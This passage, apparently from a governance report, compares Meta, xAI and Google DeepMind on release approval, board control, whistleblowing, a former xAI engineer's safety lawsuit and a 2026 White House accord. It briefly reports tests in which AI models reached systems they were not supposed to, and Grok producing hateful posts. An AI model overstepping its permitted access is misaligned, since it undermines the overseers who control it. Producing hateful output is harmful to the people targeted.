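Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the company's push to build better models, which Weiss (2026) describes in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. Under the policy, he is therefore responsible for judging launches in which he has a strong interest. The EU's Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, tries to avoid this conflict of interest by separating risk monitoring from research and product work.

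Wang's two roles matter most where the policy is vague. Meta promises access controls to prevent theft of a "high" model's weights, but for a more dangerous "critical" model it promises heightened controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The Chief AI Officer or the director oversees those controls, so an executive responsible for Meta's commercial success in AI may decide how much security is commercially practicable.

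When Meta published the framework, it was still developing a protocol that will let employees report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and receive regular updates. Meta will protect staff who report in good faith. Every report will ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director, with no exception for complaints about either executive. Anthropic, by contrast, must offer a board member as a recipient when a complaint concerns its Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta doesn't list its board as a recipient, although California's SB 53 separately requires large developers to share certain staff reports with board members.

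The policy gives Meta's board general oversight of compliance but does not require it to approve the risk level, the release or changes to the policy. The board's independence is also limited, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and chair, controls most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each and can elect or remove every director. Zuckerberg could replace Wang for refusing to release a model, and he would be the only person who could reliably stop the release of a dangerous model that Wang had approved.

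Meta promises to make some of this process public. The preparedness reports it publishes when it releases frontier models should explain the decision to deploy and the internal process that recommended it. Readers could therefore learn whether Wang, the director or both had approved a model, information that Google DeepMind does not promise to reveal about its own models.

### xAI after the SpaceX purchase

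xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has changed more than its policy this year. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, the business became SpaceXAI in July, and Musk announced another new name in October. SpaceX's directors are now ultimately responsible for it, alongside rockets and satellites.

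The xAI (2026) *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* took effect on 30 June, four months after the purchase, but does not mention SpaceX or its board. It concerns "xAI LLC", and a limited liability company does not need its own board because its owner can manage it directly. Anyone trying to identify the responsible directors would therefore have to look to the parent company.

xAI promises to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". It describes the evidence that goes into this decision at some length, including tests, expert attacks on the model and a margin of safety, but it does not identify the person or group that makes it. xAI does assign "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for serious incidents. Nothing in the framework gives them power over a release.

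The framework lists "Employee escalation" as one way the company may learn about an incident. It does not specify whom employees should contact, what happens to a report, or whether they can report a breach that has not yet caused an incident. In the governance section, the company commits to legal and compliance reviews to make sure that staff follow the framework, but it does not commit to sharing the results with anyone outside those teams.

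xAI's vagueness about who decides helps it under SB 53, which penalises large developers for breaking their published frameworks. If Meta released a model without its Chief AI Officer's approval, a prosecutor could cite the rule Meta had broken. At xAI, almost any manager could accept the risk without contradicting the published framework.

### The engineer who sued xAI

A dispute at xAI suggests how little an employee can do once managers reject a warning. In June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in California, days before SpaceX was due to go public. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim claims to have been fired for raising safety concerns.

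Kim worked on Grok and left in September 2025. *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the complaint describes repeated objections that xAI was not prioritizing safety. Kim was especially worried that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information useful for weapons of mass destruction. The complaint argues that these worries proved right when Grok later produced hateful posts and compared itself to Hitler.

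If Kim is right, xAI was not keeping its public promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined the other companies in agreeing to publish a safety policy. It released a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the final policy is dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), more than three months after that deadline. Kim therefore had no final policy to cite for most of the summer before leaving. The policy begins with the statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security" when developing its models.

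These are one side's allegations, and xAI may have had other reasons for ending Kim's employment. Neither company had commented when the suit became public. It isn't known whether executives investigated Kim's concerns, whether anyone raised them with a director, or whether xAI changed Grok because of them. The suit relies on laws about consumer protection, unfair business practices, weapons and other matters, not on a breach of the safety policy. SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect about three months after Kim left.

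Kim's concerns reached a court nine months after that departure. The threat of a lawsuit may make managers more careful about dismissing the next engineer, but the lawsuit itself comes much too late to stop a release. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The rankings cover much more than governance, so they only weakly support Kim's account.

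### What the companies gain and lose

At all three companies, the people who run or own the business handle any objection raised to the highest level. None of the companies has a counterpart to OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's trust that could take it up. The parent companies' directors also have no special duty to the public. The business judgment rule lets them hold back a profitable model, but unlike OpenAI's directors, they are not required to disregard lost sales when deciding safety questions.

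The simpler structure does have advantages. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. Zuckerberg has the legal power and the practical control at Meta, so if he ordered a model withdrawn, the order would almost certainly stand. Alphabet and Meta also earn most of their money from advertising, so a three-month delay to one model would hurt them less than it would hurt a company that sells little besides AI models.

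Clear responsibility is supposed to be another advantage, but only Meta has really achieved it on paper. If a Meta model caused a disaster, investigators would know which two executives to question, whereas at Google DeepMind and xAI they would first have to find out who had made the decision.

Ordinary stockholders' votes have little effect against a controlling owner. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes between them, and Musk controls SpaceX. Stockholders can still sue directors for failing to oversee the company. But a claim over AI safety at Alphabet would be harder to bring than the one over food safety at Blue Bell, because Alphabet's directors could reply that they also oversee a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business.

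### A board committee by agreement

The heads of Google, Meta and xAI have since agreed to give their boards a larger role. On 29 September 2026, Sundar Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk joined other AI leaders in signing a White House accord on frontier models. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models reached systems they were not supposed to. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have an independent board committee that receives reports from the teams running safety controls and from internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

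This would fill the largest gap in all three policies. A Google safety team could report a disputed decision to directors without first working out which "governance function" had made it. Outside auditors would also give directors evidence that did not come from the executives who wanted to release the model.

IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls at large corporations. The comparison is useful, but financial controls work partly because securities law requires them and punishes executives who certify false accounts. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and it created no regulator to check whether a company had kept its commitments.

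Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord calls for the committees to oversee safety and see that problems get fixed, but it doesn't call for them to approve releases. A committee at Meta could learn in January that the company had released a model in December over its safety director's objections. The committee could demand better safeguards, but if Zuckerberg disagreed, he would have the votes to replace its members.
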